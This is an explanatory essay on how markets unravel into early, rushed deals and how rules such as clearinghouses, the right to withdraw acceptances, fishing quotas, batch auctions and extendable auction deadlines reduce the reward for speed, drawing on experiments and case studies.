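Real markets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one rule. In their 2009 experiment, Niederle and Roth built a small market in a laboratory at Harvard Business School and changed only the rules about offers.

Five students played firms and six played applicants. The firms had fixed qualities from 1 to 5. The applicants would end up with qualities from 1 to 6, but at the start nobody knew who would be which. Each market lasted nine periods. In periods 1, 4 and 7 every applicant received a signal, a random whole number from 1 to 10. In period 7 the applicants were ranked by the sum of their signals and given qualities from 6 for the highest down to 1 for the lowest. Firms saw all the signals, while applicants saw only their own.

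Each firm could hire one applicant, and both then earned points equal to the product of their qualities, with each point worth 10 cents. If firm 4 hired the applicant of quality 5, each earned 20 points. Anyone unmatched earned nothing. The firms' total earnings are highest when the best firm hires the best applicant, the second-best firm hires the second-best applicant, and so on, for a total of 30 + 20 + 12 + 6 + 2 = 70 points. Random pairing would give 52.5 points on average, or 75 percent of the maximum.

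A firm could make one offer per period, with three periods between signals and three more after the last. Firms that waited for full information therefore still had time to make offers to several people. Niederle and Roth wanted to rule out a shortage of time as a reason to start early.

The experiment had three sets of rules. Under the first, firms could make exploding or open offers, and acceptance was binding. Under the second, firms could make only open offers, which applicants could hold until the last period, and acceptance was again binding. Under the third, firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant who had accepted could withdraw and take a better offer for a one-point penalty.

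### One applicant's decision

An example shows why these rules might matter. Suppose a good first signal gives an applicant equal chances of ending up with quality 3, 4, 5 or 6, and firm 3 makes an exploding offer. Accepting earns an average of 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 points. If everyone else waits until period 7, a quality-6 applicant will go to firm 5, a quality-5 applicant to firm 4, and so on. Waiting then earns 30, 20, 12 or 6 points, an average of 17, so the applicant should refuse.

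Now suppose that firms 4 and 5 hire two of the other applicants early. The best remaining job is at firm 3, which has already made the applicant an offer and may not repeat it if turned down. If the two early hires were a random pair, waiting is worth only 10.2 points. An applicant who thinks it even slightly more likely than not that the top firms will move early should therefore take the offer. The offer and the applicant's abilities are the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because the applicant expects others to behave differently.

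If an applicant accepts firm 3's early offer and can't later withdraw, the firm gets an average quality of 4.5, compared with 4 if it had waited. If the offer stays open instead, the applicant holds it, leaves for a better firm if they turn out to be a 5 or a 6, and otherwise stays. If the other firms wait, firm 3 can replace an applicant who leaves with the one of quality 4, but it must keep one who turns out to be a 3. Its average falls to 3.75, which is worse than if it had waited. The same is true if the applicant can accept and then withdraw at a loss of one point. Either rule removes the firm's reason to make an early offer, and the applicant no longer needs the courage to refuse one.

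Theory alone could not predict what people would do, because under all three sets of rules no one can gain by moving first if everyone else waits. Niederle and Roth expected waiting to break down more easily under exploding offers and binding acceptance.

### What happened

Each group played 20 markets, and the results below come from the last five, when behavior had settled. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum. A blocking pair is a firm and an applicant who would both have preferred each other to what they got.

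| Rules | First lasting acceptance after one signal | After two signals | After all three signals | Efficiency | Blocking pairs per market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploding offers, binding acceptance | 71% | 29% | 0% | 93% | about 3 |
| Open offers only | 0% | 23% | 77% | 96% | about 1 |
| Acceptance can be withdrawn for one point | 30% | 10% | 60% | 98% | about 1 |

With exploding offers and binding acceptance, at least one applicant in each of the 35 markets accepted an offer before applicants' final qualities were known. Even the two best firms made only about 20 percent of their successful offers after the last signal, compared with roughly 90 percent under the other rules.

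Either change of rules was enough to delay most of the matching. When applicants could withdraw, at least two-thirds of the firms still made an exploding offer in each of the last five markets. These offers had lost most of their effect, because an applicant's right to withdraw makes an early contract nearly useless to the firm. Buyouts in the insurance model, by contrast, encourage early contracts by giving the firm a way out.

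In the first five markets, the groups made deals about equally early under all three sets of rules, and differences appeared only as they gained experience. That makes the result more relevant to real reforms, which usually start in a market that has already unraveled.

The efficiency gap is only three to five percentage points, partly because even random pairing earns 75 percent. Of the 25 points that good matching could add, the market with exploding offers captured about 18, the market with open offers 21, and the market with withdrawal 23. The first signal also counted toward the final ranking, so employers who hired early had some relevant information. The loss could be much larger where early information is poorer.

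In one session, an applicant in a group that could withdraw never accepted an offer, which in effect left that market with five applicants. Niederle and Roth kept the session in their timing results but left it out of their main efficiency results. Including it weakens the statistical evidence for the advantage of withdrawal over exploding offers (the chance of a gap that large arising by luck rises from 1 to 7 percent). The findings on timing and blocking pairs do not depend on the exclusion.

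The experiment also made withdrawal easy. A better firm always paid at least one point more, so leaving for it was worthwhile, and nobody's reputation suffered. Outside the laboratory, a law student who has accepted a judge's offer almost never backs out. The players were students with small sums at stake, in 19 sessions. They could not bargain over pay, and they all agreed on which firms were best. Real candidates disagree about that, which may make losing a particular one matter less. The results are good evidence that these rules can cause or prevent unraveling, but the size of the effect in any real market has to be measured in that market.

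### Who gained from the early market

Early matching moved far more money between players than it destroyed. The best firm earned about 16 percent less with exploding offers than with open offers, while firm 2, the second weakest, earned 45 percent more. Firm 1, the weakest, also gained. If everyone waits, firm 2 can expect the applicant of quality 3 and firm 1 the applicant of quality 2, but a randomly picked applicant has an average quality of 3.5. The weakest firms therefore do better by hiring almost anyone before the signals come in than by waiting for the applicants the other firms leave.

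The applicants' results followed the same pattern. The two best applicants ended up at firms 10 to 17 percent worse than under the other rules, while the applicant of quality 3 ended up at firms about 50 percent better. Firm 5's hires were on average less than one quality level above firm 2's in the early market, compared with about three levels with open offers.

Kozinski's defense of early offers makes sense in this light. Niederle and Roth think such gains help explain why people in an unraveled market often cannot agree on a remedy. A reform that raises total earnings by a few percent can cut a weak firm's income by nearly a third, which gives that firm good reason to oppose it.

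## Rules that stopped early hiring, and rules that failed

Many professions have tried to stop early hiring by agreeing that nobody may make an offer before a set date, but these agreements have often collapsed within a few years. Clearinghouses have a better record. The National Resident Matching Program, which dates from 1952, fills almost all first hospital jobs for new doctors in the United States, more than 20,000 a year. *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement* (Niederle and Roth, 2007) lists dozens of others, for pharmacists, psychologists, dentists and Reform rabbis.

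### How a clearinghouse works

Applicants and hospitals still arrange their own interviews. Each then sends the clearinghouse a ranked list, and a computer assigns the jobs using a version of deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. A made-up example with three applicants and three hospitals, each with one job, shows the steps.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
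| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | City | Lakeside | Hill |
| Ben | City | Hill | Lakeside |
| Cara | Lakeside | City | Hill |
| City hospital | Cara | Ben | Ana |
| Lakeside hospital | Ana | Cara | Ben |
| Hill hospital | Ana | Ben | Cara |

Everyone applies to their first choice. City receives applications from Ana and Ben, prefers Ben, and rejects Ana. It holds Ben's application without hiring him yet. Ana then applies to Lakeside, which rejects Cara because it prefers Ana. Cara applies to City, which prefers her to Ben and rejects him. Ben applies to Hill, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a job, so the procedure stops and the applications on hold become contracts. Cara goes to City, Ana to Lakeside and Ben to Hill.

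This result is stable, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both rather have each other than the match they got. Ana would prefer City, but City has Cara, whom it ranks higher. Hill would prefer Ana, but she likes Lakeside better. The result is stable for any set of lists, because an applicant who prefers another hospital to the one they got must already have applied there and lost the place to people the hospital ranked higher. So if an applicant and a hospital consider a private deal, one of them has no reason to agree.

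Other procedures leave such reasons in place. Several British regions built their own clearinghouses after early hiring became a problem in the 1960s. Newcastle's multiplied the ranks that each applicant and employer gave each other, then matched the pairs with the lowest products first. It broke ties by giving more weight to the applicant's ranking. In the example, Ben ranks City first and City ranks him second, which gives 2. Cara and Lakeside also score 2, so both pairs match and Ana is left with Hill. But Ana prefers Lakeside to Hill, and Lakeside prefers Ana to Cara. If they foresee this, Lakeside will offer Ana the job before the match and she will accept.

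Under Newcastle's system, Ana could also have got Lakeside by ranking it first, so applicants there had to guess how to order their lists. Under deferred acceptance, she loses nothing by ranking City first.

The British clearinghouses that produced stable results lasted, and most of the others failed. Other differences between regions could explain this, so John Kagel and Roth (2000) compared the Newcastle procedure with a stable one from Edinburgh in otherwise identical laboratory markets. Players adopted the Edinburgh procedure and kept using it, but in the Newcastle markets they continued to make deals before the clearinghouse ran. Niederle and Roth report in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market* that they know of about a hundred markets that have used a stable clearinghouse, and that it failed in only a handful of them.

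Hospitals may do slightly better and applicants slightly worse when hospitals make the offers than when applicants apply to hospitals, though in the example both procedures give the same result. In 1998 the American program switched to a procedure closer to the one in which applicants apply. In tests on the program's real lists, the change affected about one applicant in a thousand.

A stable match does not always prevent early hiring. Hill will get Ben in the match but would rather have Ana. It could phone her months earlier, before she knows what Lakeside thinks of her, and give her an hour to decide. If she doubts that the other hospitals will wait for the match, she may well accept, and Hill will have hired the candidate it preferred. Toronto law firms that hired their trainees through summer jobs also had a stable match, and Ontario's law society abandoned it for the 2004–2005 training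 year.

### Why an agreed date is often not enough

Suppose the three hospitals have no clearinghouse but agree to make no offers before June 1. That morning, City offers its job to Cara and gives her a week to decide. Cara would rather work at Lakeside, so she waits. Lakeside has made its offer to Ana, who is waiting for City. If Cara finally turns City down, City will want Ben, but he may have accepted Hill's job by then. City would do better to give Cara only an hour, and better still to break the agreement and phone her on May 31.

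Economists call this congestion, meaning that the market has too little time for all the offers people would like to make and consider. A common date brings everyone into the market at once but doesn't speed up the offers and refusals, and the chains of waiting get much longer when there are hundreds of jobs. A computer can work through the same chains in moments. Niederle and Roth blame congestion for the failure of many rules about when employers may make offers and how long they must leave them open.

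Federal law clerk hiring is the best-known failure of this kind. Christopher Avery, Christine Jolls, Richard Posner and Roth studied it in 2001 and again in 2007. Over about two decades, the judges tried a series of reforms, which lasted three years on average. The most successful began in 2003 and moved hiring about a year closer to graduation, to September of the students' last year.

Even then, judges hired in a rush. Most of their offers were exploding offers, and students often accepted at once, even from judges who weren't their favorites. Many students got only one offer, and many judges had no time for a second round. Niederle and Roth report that many judges were soon making offers shortly before the permitted date. A judge who made offers a few days early had just as much information about the students and could choose from all of them, so judges who kept to the agreement were at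 a disadvantage.

The plan collapsed after the federal appeals court in Washington abandoned it in January 2013. A new plan, announced in 2018, asked judges to wait to hire until June after the students' second year, about three months earlier than the old date, and to leave each offer open for at least 24 hours. That gives a student time to call another judge, but hardly enough for a new interview in another city. Joining was voluntary, and some judges kept hiring earlier.

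College football's governing body also failed to hold the bowls to a date for signing teams, and gave up after the 1990 season. The reform that succeeded also relied on a date, but the bowls and teams agreed to it themselves. Four major bowls and six athletic conferences (groups of teams) eventually joined. They controlled the most valuable games, so a bowl that broke the agreement would have found few good teams to sign.

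### How the gastroenterologists' match failed

Before 1986 the gastroenterologists had also tried guidelines on when to make offers, but these failed. That year they joined a clearinghouse for several medical specialties, which ran a year before the jobs began and usually filled more than 90 percent of the positions.

Applicants were in short supply in 1996, and the match filled only 75 percent of its positions. Programs then began to hire outside it. They withdrew 16 percent of the positions they had advertised for the match in 1997, 44 percent in 1998 and 60 percent in 1999, which left only 14 positions.

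The shortage cannot be the whole explanation. The match for infectious disease survived even though it had fewer applicants than positions every year from 1994 to 1998, with as few as 0.68 applicants per position. C. Nicholas McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2005) suspected that the surprise caused the damage, and tested this by changing supply and demand in small laboratory markets.

When the players acting as applicants outnumbered the jobs, they were eager to accept early offers, but employers had little reason to make any. When applicants were scarce and everyone knew it, employers made early offers, but applicants preferred to wait for the match. The match broke down when applicants were scarce and only employers knew it. Employers could tell from how few applications they received, so they made early offers, and applicants accepted them because they still believed jobs were hard to get.

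The gastroenterologists' market in 1996 looks much like that last case, because the shortage was new and residents had little way to know about it. The experiment shows that such a surprise is enough to break a match, but it doesn't quite prove that this match broke for that reason. If it did, publishing the number of applicants early might have saved it.

The shortage of applicants soon ended, but the match did not recover. Programs still thought good candidates were scarce, and many no longer trusted the match to provide them. Each position that programs withdrew made the match less attractive to everyone still in it.

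Exploding offers came back. In January 2005 Niederle, Roth and Deborah Proctor, a gastroenterologist, surveyed the directors of 154 training programs, and 64 replied. A fifth of those who replied said no candidate had taken more than an hour to answer an offer. About 43 percent had sped up an offer because the candidate held another one, and nearly half had made offers before they finished their interviews. Of the 44 programs that gave dates, 11 had finished making offers by November 15 and 12 had not begun. Most interviews for jobs starting in 2005 took place about three months earlier than in specialties that still had a match.

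Fifty of the 60 directors who answered the question said a match would be better if most programs adhered to it. Many of the others said "most" would not be enough for them. While Proctor was organizing the restart, she got several emails a day from directors who wanted assurance that their competitors would take part. She read these emails as a warning that if the competitors cheated, these directors would too.

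### The right to back out

Niederle, Roth and Proctor proposed a rule borrowed partly from graduate school admissions. An applicant who had accepted an early offer could still enter the match and list only the programs they liked better. If one of those took them, the early promise would lapse, and otherwise they would keep the early job. Hill could then gain almost nothing by rushing Ana, because she would accept Hill's offer, list City and Lakeside in the match, and go to Lakeside.

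The four professional organizations adopted a weaker version. Their *Resolution Regarding Gastroenterology Fellowship Applicants* lets an applicant who has accepted an early job keep interviewing elsewhere, but the applicant must resign that job before submitting a list to the match, by the first week of June. If Ana resigned from Hill and neither City nor Lakeside wanted her, she could end up without a job, because Hill would be free to leave her off its list. An anxious applicant might therefore keep the early job, so the rule protects confident applicants better than anxious ones.

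Early offers are still risky for programs because an applicant who accepts one can later resign. Hill must hold a place for Ana for months while she can interview anywhere, and if she resigns in May, Hill has lost time it could have spent on other candidates. Lakeside no longer has to call Ana early just because Hill might, since she remains available even after accepting Hill's offer. A program also loses nothing by waiting for an applicant who likes it best, because the match always pairs an applicant and a program that rank each other first.

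The resolution also binds programs. They may not withdraw a position from the match after a set deadline to fill it privately, and the organization that runs the match can impose penalties. Each program must give applicants a copy of the resolution, so they know that they can accept an offer under pressure and resign later. If applicants didn't know this, their right to resign would do little to reassure employers.

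The new match first ran in June 2006 and filled 276 of 283 positions. A year later it filled 313 of 325. *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match* (Niederle, Proctor and Roth, 2008) describes a second survey of program directors, held after the 2007 match. Half the programs had started interviewing by October 2004 for jobs beginning in 2006. For jobs beginning in 2008, half had started by February 2007, about four months closer to the start of work.

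Compliance was good but incomplete. Five of the 58 programs in the match (9 percent) admitted making offers before it, seven offers in all. Several were for research posts or unusual arrangements, such as Air Force funding for an officer's training. In the first year, 19 of 65 programs interviewed someone who already held an outside offer. Only five of those programs were asked to hurry, and none agreed.

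These figures may be too favorable, because directors were reporting on their own conduct and fewer than half replied. About 90 percent of the programs that replied were in the match, compared with roughly 80 percent of all programs. The survey also doesn't report how many applicants resigned from an early job. That number could be tiny even if the rule works perfectly, because the rule is meant to discourage early offers. The match and the right to resign were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

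Research posts remained a weak point in the match. *The gastro fellowship match after five years* (2011), a blog post about a review by Proctor and colleagues, reports that the match for 2011 jobs filled 362 of 383 positions. But good research candidates had become scarce, and the reviewers knew of several who had received offers outside the match. Some gastroenterologists wanted to close the loopholes. Proctor later said that investigations had found little evidence of abuse, and she put offers outside the match at less than 10 percent. By then the match had moved to November or December, six or seven months before the jobs began.

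### The April 15 rule

American graduate schools have no clearinghouse, but they have kept their admissions from unraveling. Under a resolution of the Council of Graduate Schools, which the large majority of universities adopted, students need not answer an offer of financial support before April 15. In the version that Niederle and Roth quote, a student who gives in to pressure and accepts sooner may resign in writing at any time up to April 15. After that date the acceptance is binding, and another university needs proof of a release before it can take the student.

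A department that demands an answer in February breaks the rule and gains little. The student can say yes and still leave for a better offer in March. Until the student resigns, the department cannot offer the place to anyone else, and by then other good candidates may have made their final choice. Because the department bears most of the risk, nobody has to catch violations to discourage them.

Undergraduate admissions in the same country went differently. Many colleges let students apply early, in October or November of their last school year, usually to only one college, and some required those admitted to attend. In the late 1990s many highly ranked universities filled 40 to 60 percent of their places through early admission, before they could see the students' fall grades. The comparison is imperfect, since a college admits far more people than a graduate department and students value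 certainty at 17. Still, the experiment at Harvard with the same two kinds of rule supports the same conclusion.

### Wall Street's pause

Private equity firms hire many of their junior staff from investment banks, making offers to new bankers for jobs that begin up to two years later. In 2010 they usually waited until the bankers had about 11 months of training. According to Fortune (2024), the hiring season opened in September in 2019, in July in 2023, and at the end of June in 2024, when many recruits had not yet started work at their banks.

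The firms already had evidence that this was too early. Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity’s Race to Poach Junior Bankers Finds Its Limit* (2023) reports that some firms that tried to fill their 2024 intake in autumn 2022 found too few candidates who were ready and had to recruit again the next year. Some of the bankers they had interviewed had not yet completed a deal.

The banks objected because they paid for the training and because a banker with a future job at a client has a conflict of interest. In June 2025 JPMorgan told its new recruits that it would dismiss anyone who accepted a job elsewhere within their first 18 months. Apollo, one of the largest private equity firms, then wrote to candidates that it would "not formally interview and extend offers this year" for jobs starting in 2027. Banking Dive reports that General Atlantic sent a similar letter the next day, and TPG also stopped.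 Goldman Sachs planned to make new analysts certify every three months that they had not lined up another job.

Private equity firms accounted for about a quarter of banks' revenue from advising on mergers and acquisitions in the first half of 2025, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), so banks had reason to be careful with them. JPMorgan therefore aimed its threat at its own recruits. More than a decade earlier, Morgan Stanley had tried to stop first-year bankers from talking to recruiters, but dropped the policy after some of them complained and ignored it.

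The pause lasted about six months. On a Sunday evening in January 2026, firms and headhunters told bankers to come to interviews the next day, and some candidates had offers by Monday night. Private Equity Wire's *Private equity firms restart delayed graduate hiring after recruitment backlash* names eight firms that took part, including Blackstone, Carlyle and all three that had paused. One New York banker started interviewing at 7:30 a.m. and by 9 p.m. had accepted a job that would start 20 months later, according to eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee*, citing the Financial Times. A recruit who had joined JPMorgan the previous summer was still well within the 18 months.

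The delay did some good. Recruiters said the candidates were sharper and better prepared, according to Yahoo Finance's *Private equity recruiting returned with its usual chaos* (2026). That is plausible after six more months of work, though recruiters aren't neutral judges of their own candidates. But the pause changed only the date. The firms still wanted the same people, candidates still had only hours to decide, and no rule made it safe for a firm to hold back once another had started.

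Banks were still complaining about early hiring in October 2026, when Citi cut its program for junior bankers from three years to two so that they could win promotion sooner. Rogelberg (2026), in *Citi shortens its analyst program to two years*, quotes Citi executive David Friedland on how hard it is to choose another field "in the first month you land on Wall Street". Earlier promotion at least gives bankers a reason to stay, whereas a threat of dismissal mainly encourages them to hide their next job.

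### What made the difference

Employers make early offers in private and can evade a rule on hiring dates by calling an offer a conversation, so rules that depended on catching offenders did badly. The right to back out of an accepted offer needs much less policing, because applicants who want a better job enforce it themselves. But it works only if applicants can use it without ruining their reputations, and a law student who backed out on a judge could hardly count on that.

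Participation matters more at the start than later. Directors of gastroenterology programs wanted to know whether particular competitors would join the match, and without those competitors it would have failed however many other programs joined. Once most of the large programs had joined, the programs that stayed out did limited harm. In the 2007 survey, seven programs outside the match hired five people in total, while 61 programs inside it hired 192. A private equity firm that waits alone is more exposed, since its closest competitors can hire within a day the candidates it wants.

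Being able to back out of early agreements is valuable, but football bowls and teams stopped dealing early without it. There were few of them, their actions were public, and the main ones had signed a contract with one another. Such a contract is hard to write in a market with hundreds of employers, and even harder to monitor.

Employers with a fixed number of places also find it harder to wait. A hospital with one job cannot make three offers and hope that two people refuse, and a bowl cannot add a third team to its game. A graduate department can often take one student more or fewer than it planned, so a late refusal does it less harm. This may partly explain why the April 15 rule works without a clearinghouse.

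| Case and rule | Who enforced it | Could an early deal be undone? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gastroenterology, 1986: stable match | The clearinghouse, for positions left in it | Only by breaking a promise | Worked for a decade, then collapsed after a surprise shortage of applicants |
| Gastroenterology, 2006: stable match with a right to resign | Applicants, backed by penalties from the match organization | Yes, until early June | Later interviews, nearly all positions filled, a few early offers |
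| Graduate schools: offers open until April 15 | Students, by resigning | Yes, until April 15 | No unraveling |
| Law clerks, 2003: no offers before September | Judges' own restraint | Rarely in practice | Hiring moved about a year later but stayed rushed; collapsed in 2013 |
| Football bowls before 1992: date set by the governing body | The governing body | Rarely in practice | Bowls ignored it, and the governing body gave up |
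| Football bowls from 1992: choice after the regular season | The bowls and teams, by contract | Members avoided early deals | The top two teams met whenever the contracts allowed |
| Private equity, 2025: dismissal threat and voluntary pause | JPMorgan, against its own recruits; each firm for itself | No rule allowed it | Hiring stopped for about six months, then resumed with same-day offers |

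## How rules reduced the reward for speed in fishing, trading, auctions and science

Early hiring produces bad matches, but rushing in commercial fishing can kill people. Economists have measured how much of that danger went away when regulators gave each boat a guaranteed share of the catch. Other fields have proposed or adopted different rules to discourage racing. Economists want stock exchanges to treat orders that arrive close together as simultaneous, some auction sites extend the deadline when somebody bids late, and some scientific journals give credit for coming second.

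### A guaranteed share of the catch

American fishing workers die on the job at about 30 times the average rate for all industries. Severe weather contributed to 61 percent of the country's fatal fishing vessel accidents from 2000 to 2009, according to *A Safer Catch* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022). Whether a boat goes out in bad weather depends partly on how regulators limit the catch.

Regulators often set one catch limit for the whole fleet and close the season when the boats reach it. Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tons and each can catch 10 tons a day. If they all fish every day, the season lasts ten days and each boat lands 100 tons. If one boat sits out a two-day storm while the others fish, it will land only 82 tons, because its rivals take 180 tons during the storm and it gets a tenth of what remains. If all ten boats stayed in port during the storm, each would still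 land 100 tons. Lisa Pfeiffer, an economist at the US fisheries agency, said that under such rules any delay "results in the fish being taken by someone else" (NOAA Fisheries, *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered*, 2016).

Crews responded by working around the clock, overloading their boats and putting off repairs. Regulators tried to slow them by restricting boat length, engine power, gear and crew size, but owners spent their money on whatever the rules didn't restrict. By the early 2000s, the fleet in Alaska's Bristol Bay caught the year's limit of red king crab in only four to six days.

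An individual quota gives each boat the right to a share of the total catch, regardless of when it fishes. In the example, a boat with a quota of 100 tons can wait out the storm and still catch its 100 tons later.

*Slowing the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) tested whether quotas slow the race by matching 39 American fisheries that had adopted them with similar ones that had not. It compared how the spread of the catch across the months of the year changed in each pair. On average, boats with quotas spread their fishing over an extra month, according to KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017). The National Academies' *The Use of Limited Access Privilege Programs in Mixed-Use Fisheries* (2021) also found very strong evidence that quotas curb the race.

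In a few fisheries, the season got shorter. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues report in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices* that after New England adopted quotas, boats spread out their catch of cod but concentrated their catch of haddock and yellowtail flounder. A boat can be in only one place at a time, so spreading out the catch of one fish can mean bunching the catch of another. Birkenbach, Cojocaru and colleagues also show, with a mathematical model in *Seasonal Harvest Patterns in Multispecies Fisheries*, that a quota alone does not make a boat's owner wait to fish. The quota removes the penalty for waiting, but the owner still needs a reason to wait, such as a better price or a storm. If a large catch doesn't push down the price, and fish are easiest to find at the start of the season, the owner will use the whole quota at once.

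### Fewer trips in dangerous weather

Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, studied boats that catch sablefish off the American West Coast. They estimated how likely a boat was to start a trip in poor weather before and after quotas began in 2001. The annual rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent. Safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent, though better training and equipment may have contributed.

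Six years later Pfeiffer and two other economists extended the work to eight fisheries. They compared most of these with nearby fisheries whose rules had not changed in the same way. They estimated a drop of about 40 percent for sablefish, and this lower figure is safer to rely on.

| Fishery | Days open per year, before and after quotas | Boats, before and after | Rate of trips in high wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
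| West Coast sablefish | 8 → 214 | 152 → 91 | Fell about 40% |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16 → 229 | 188 → 72 | Fell about 44% (no comparison fishery) |
| Alaska red king crab | 4.5 → 93 | 243 → 70 | No clear change (no comparison fishery) |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper | 99 → 365 | 240 → 232 | Fell about 35%, together with grouper and tilefish |
| Gulf of Mexico grouper and tilefish | 365 → 365 | 550 → 324 | Fell about 35%, together with red snapper |
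| Atlantic scallops (smaller boats) | 365 → 365 | 285 → 128 | Fell about 24% |
| Pacific whiting | 161 → 199 | 34 → 23 | No change |
| West Coast groundfish | 365 → 365 | 114 → 77 | Rose more than 50% |

In 1996 Congress banned new quota programs, so managers of the sablefish fishery kept a race of a few days and followed it with a "mop-up" season, in which each boat had its own small catch limit and plenty of time to reach it. This created an accidental experiment, because the same boats fished under both systems in a single year. The economists estimate that the rate of high-wind trips was about 70 percent lower in the mop-up seasons.

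The economists also calculated how much more revenue a boat had to expect before it would set out in high wind. For scallop boats, the figure rose from about $2,300 before quotas to $6,000 afterward. For king crab boats, it was about $70,000 under quotas. They could not calculate the crab figure for the earlier period, because a crab boat that waited even a day could lose most of its fishing for the year.

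King crab crews nevertheless went out in high wind about as often as before. They wanted to finish before starting on snow crab, and whiting crews wanted to leave for Alaska in time to catch pollock. A guaranteed catch in one fishery did little to slow crews that had to hurry to another. Groundfish crews hadn't been racing, because each boat already had a catch limit for every two months. Quotas let them fish on fewer days, and they chose rougher ones. Pfeiffer and her co-authors couldn't formally test these explanations with only eight fisheries, but the pattern is plausible. Quotas helped most where a very short season became much longer.

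### Who lost when regulators handed out shares

Regulators usually based quotas on each boat's past catch. This favored established owners and left newcomers to buy or lease shares. In parts of Alaska, the right to catch halibut cost about $60 a pound in 2017, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). Owners who sold their quotas got paid for leaving, but their crews did not. *Employment and remuneration effects of IFQs* found that in the Bering Sea crab fisheries, the number of crew members fell in proportion to the number of boats, while total hours spent fishing stayed about the same. Each remaining job therefore provided more work.

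The number of boats catching groundfish in the northeastern United States fell from 601 to 450 after quotas began, and about 85 percent of earnings went to a fifth of the businesses. Alaska tried to limit such concentration in its halibut and sablefish fisheries. With few exceptions, only individuals may buy quota there, they may not lease it out, and caps limit how much one person may own.

Basing shares on past catches can also start a new race. While regulators were planning quotas for the smaller scallop boats, the number of these boats rose from 240 in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006, as owners tried to build catch records that would qualify them. The regulators then set a cutoff date that excluded most of the boats that had joined from 2004 on. A market-share guarantee for AI developers could start a similar race if it rewarded whoever was largest when it began.

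Fishers could earn more under quotas than in a race for fish, because boats no longer had to land all their fish at once. Alaskan halibut used to reach customers frozen, and is now available fresh for much of the year. But prices did not reliably rise. In one comparison with world seafood prices, 12 of 29 fisheries showed clear increases after quotas and five showed clear decreases. A second method found clear increases in only two of 36 fisheries and decreases in three. So regulators could not count on higher prices to make up for what some people lost.

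### Treating orders as simultaneous

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for $10.00 and news then makes it worth $10.05. The firm rushes to cancel its offer before its rivals can buy at the old price. If four rivals are as fast as the firm, its cancellation will arrive first only one time in five. To cover its losses the other four times, it has to charge ordinary investors a little more. All five firms also have reason to spend money on faster equipment, even though they would all get the news anyway.

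Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that follow the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moves, the other lags for an instant, and a fast trader can profit from the gap. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a gap typically lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on speed, including on a new cable between the two cities, but the profit was still there for whichever firm was fastest.

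Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. An exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them all as if they had arrived together, and trades at the single price where supply meets demand. A firm that is a microsecond faster gains only if the news breaks in the last microsecond or so before the interval closes, which is about 1/100,000 of a tenth of a second. If the news breaks earlier, the slower firms' orders get in too. The owner of the $10.00 offer can then cancel it, and if the owner doesn't, several buyers must outbid one another for the share. This pushes the price toward $10.05, so the gain no longer goes to whoever came first.

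Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) measured the size of the race using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include messages that arrived too late. Over 43 trading days in 2015, there was about one race a minute in each of the largest British shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of trading. Each race was worth little, but the economists estimate that races across the world's stock markets are worth around $5 billion a year in total.

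Exchanges have been slow to change partly because they sell speed. Trading firms pay to put their computers next to the exchange's and to receive its fastest data. Budish, Robin Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that an exchange adopting batch auctions would risk losing this income, and that competitors could copy the design if it succeeded. Traders also prefer to go where others already trade, so any new design is hard to start. Some European trading venues run very short auctions alongside continuous trading, but in 2020 Taiwan's exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading. The evidence that traders race for speed is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how a large exchange would work without that race.

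### A deadline that moves

In online auctions, bidding last can be an advantage. eBay's auctions end at a fixed time, so a bid in the final seconds leaves rivals no time to respond. Amazon, which also ran auctions in the early 2000s, extended each one until ten minutes had passed without a bid. In one sample, more than half of the eBay auctions received bids in the last ten minutes, compared with 11 percent of Amazon's. But the two sites also differed in their goods and customers, so the deadline rules might not have caused the difference in late bidding.

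In *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) recreated the two rules in a laboratory. Pairs of players bid for an imaginary item, which had a different value for each player, between $6 and $10. The higher bidder won and paid at most 25 cents more than the other's bid. Players could first bid back and forth for as long as they liked. When neither wanted to go on, each could make one late bid.

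Under the fixed ending, the auction closed after the late bids. One version delivered every late bid, and another lost a fifth of them at random, as can happen on a slow internet connection. The version with the extendable ending also lost a fifth of late bids, but any that arrived reopened the bidding. Each version had eight groups of six players, and the results cover 18 auctions per player.

In all three versions, about 40 percent of players bid late at first. By the eighteenth auction, the share with a fixed ending had risen to about 80 percent when late bids were sure to arrive, and to 50 percent when they might be lost. With the extendable ending, it had fallen to about 10 percent. Giving rivals time to reply discouraged late bidding far more than the risk of losing the bid did.

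Late bids worked because many people raise their bids only when somebody outbids them. Suppose one bidder values the item at $10 and leads with a bid of $7. A rival who values it at $8 can bid $8 at the last moment and win for $7.25. If a late bid extends the deadline, the first bidder has time to bid again and wins for $8.25. The item then goes to the person who values it more, and the seller earns an extra dollar.

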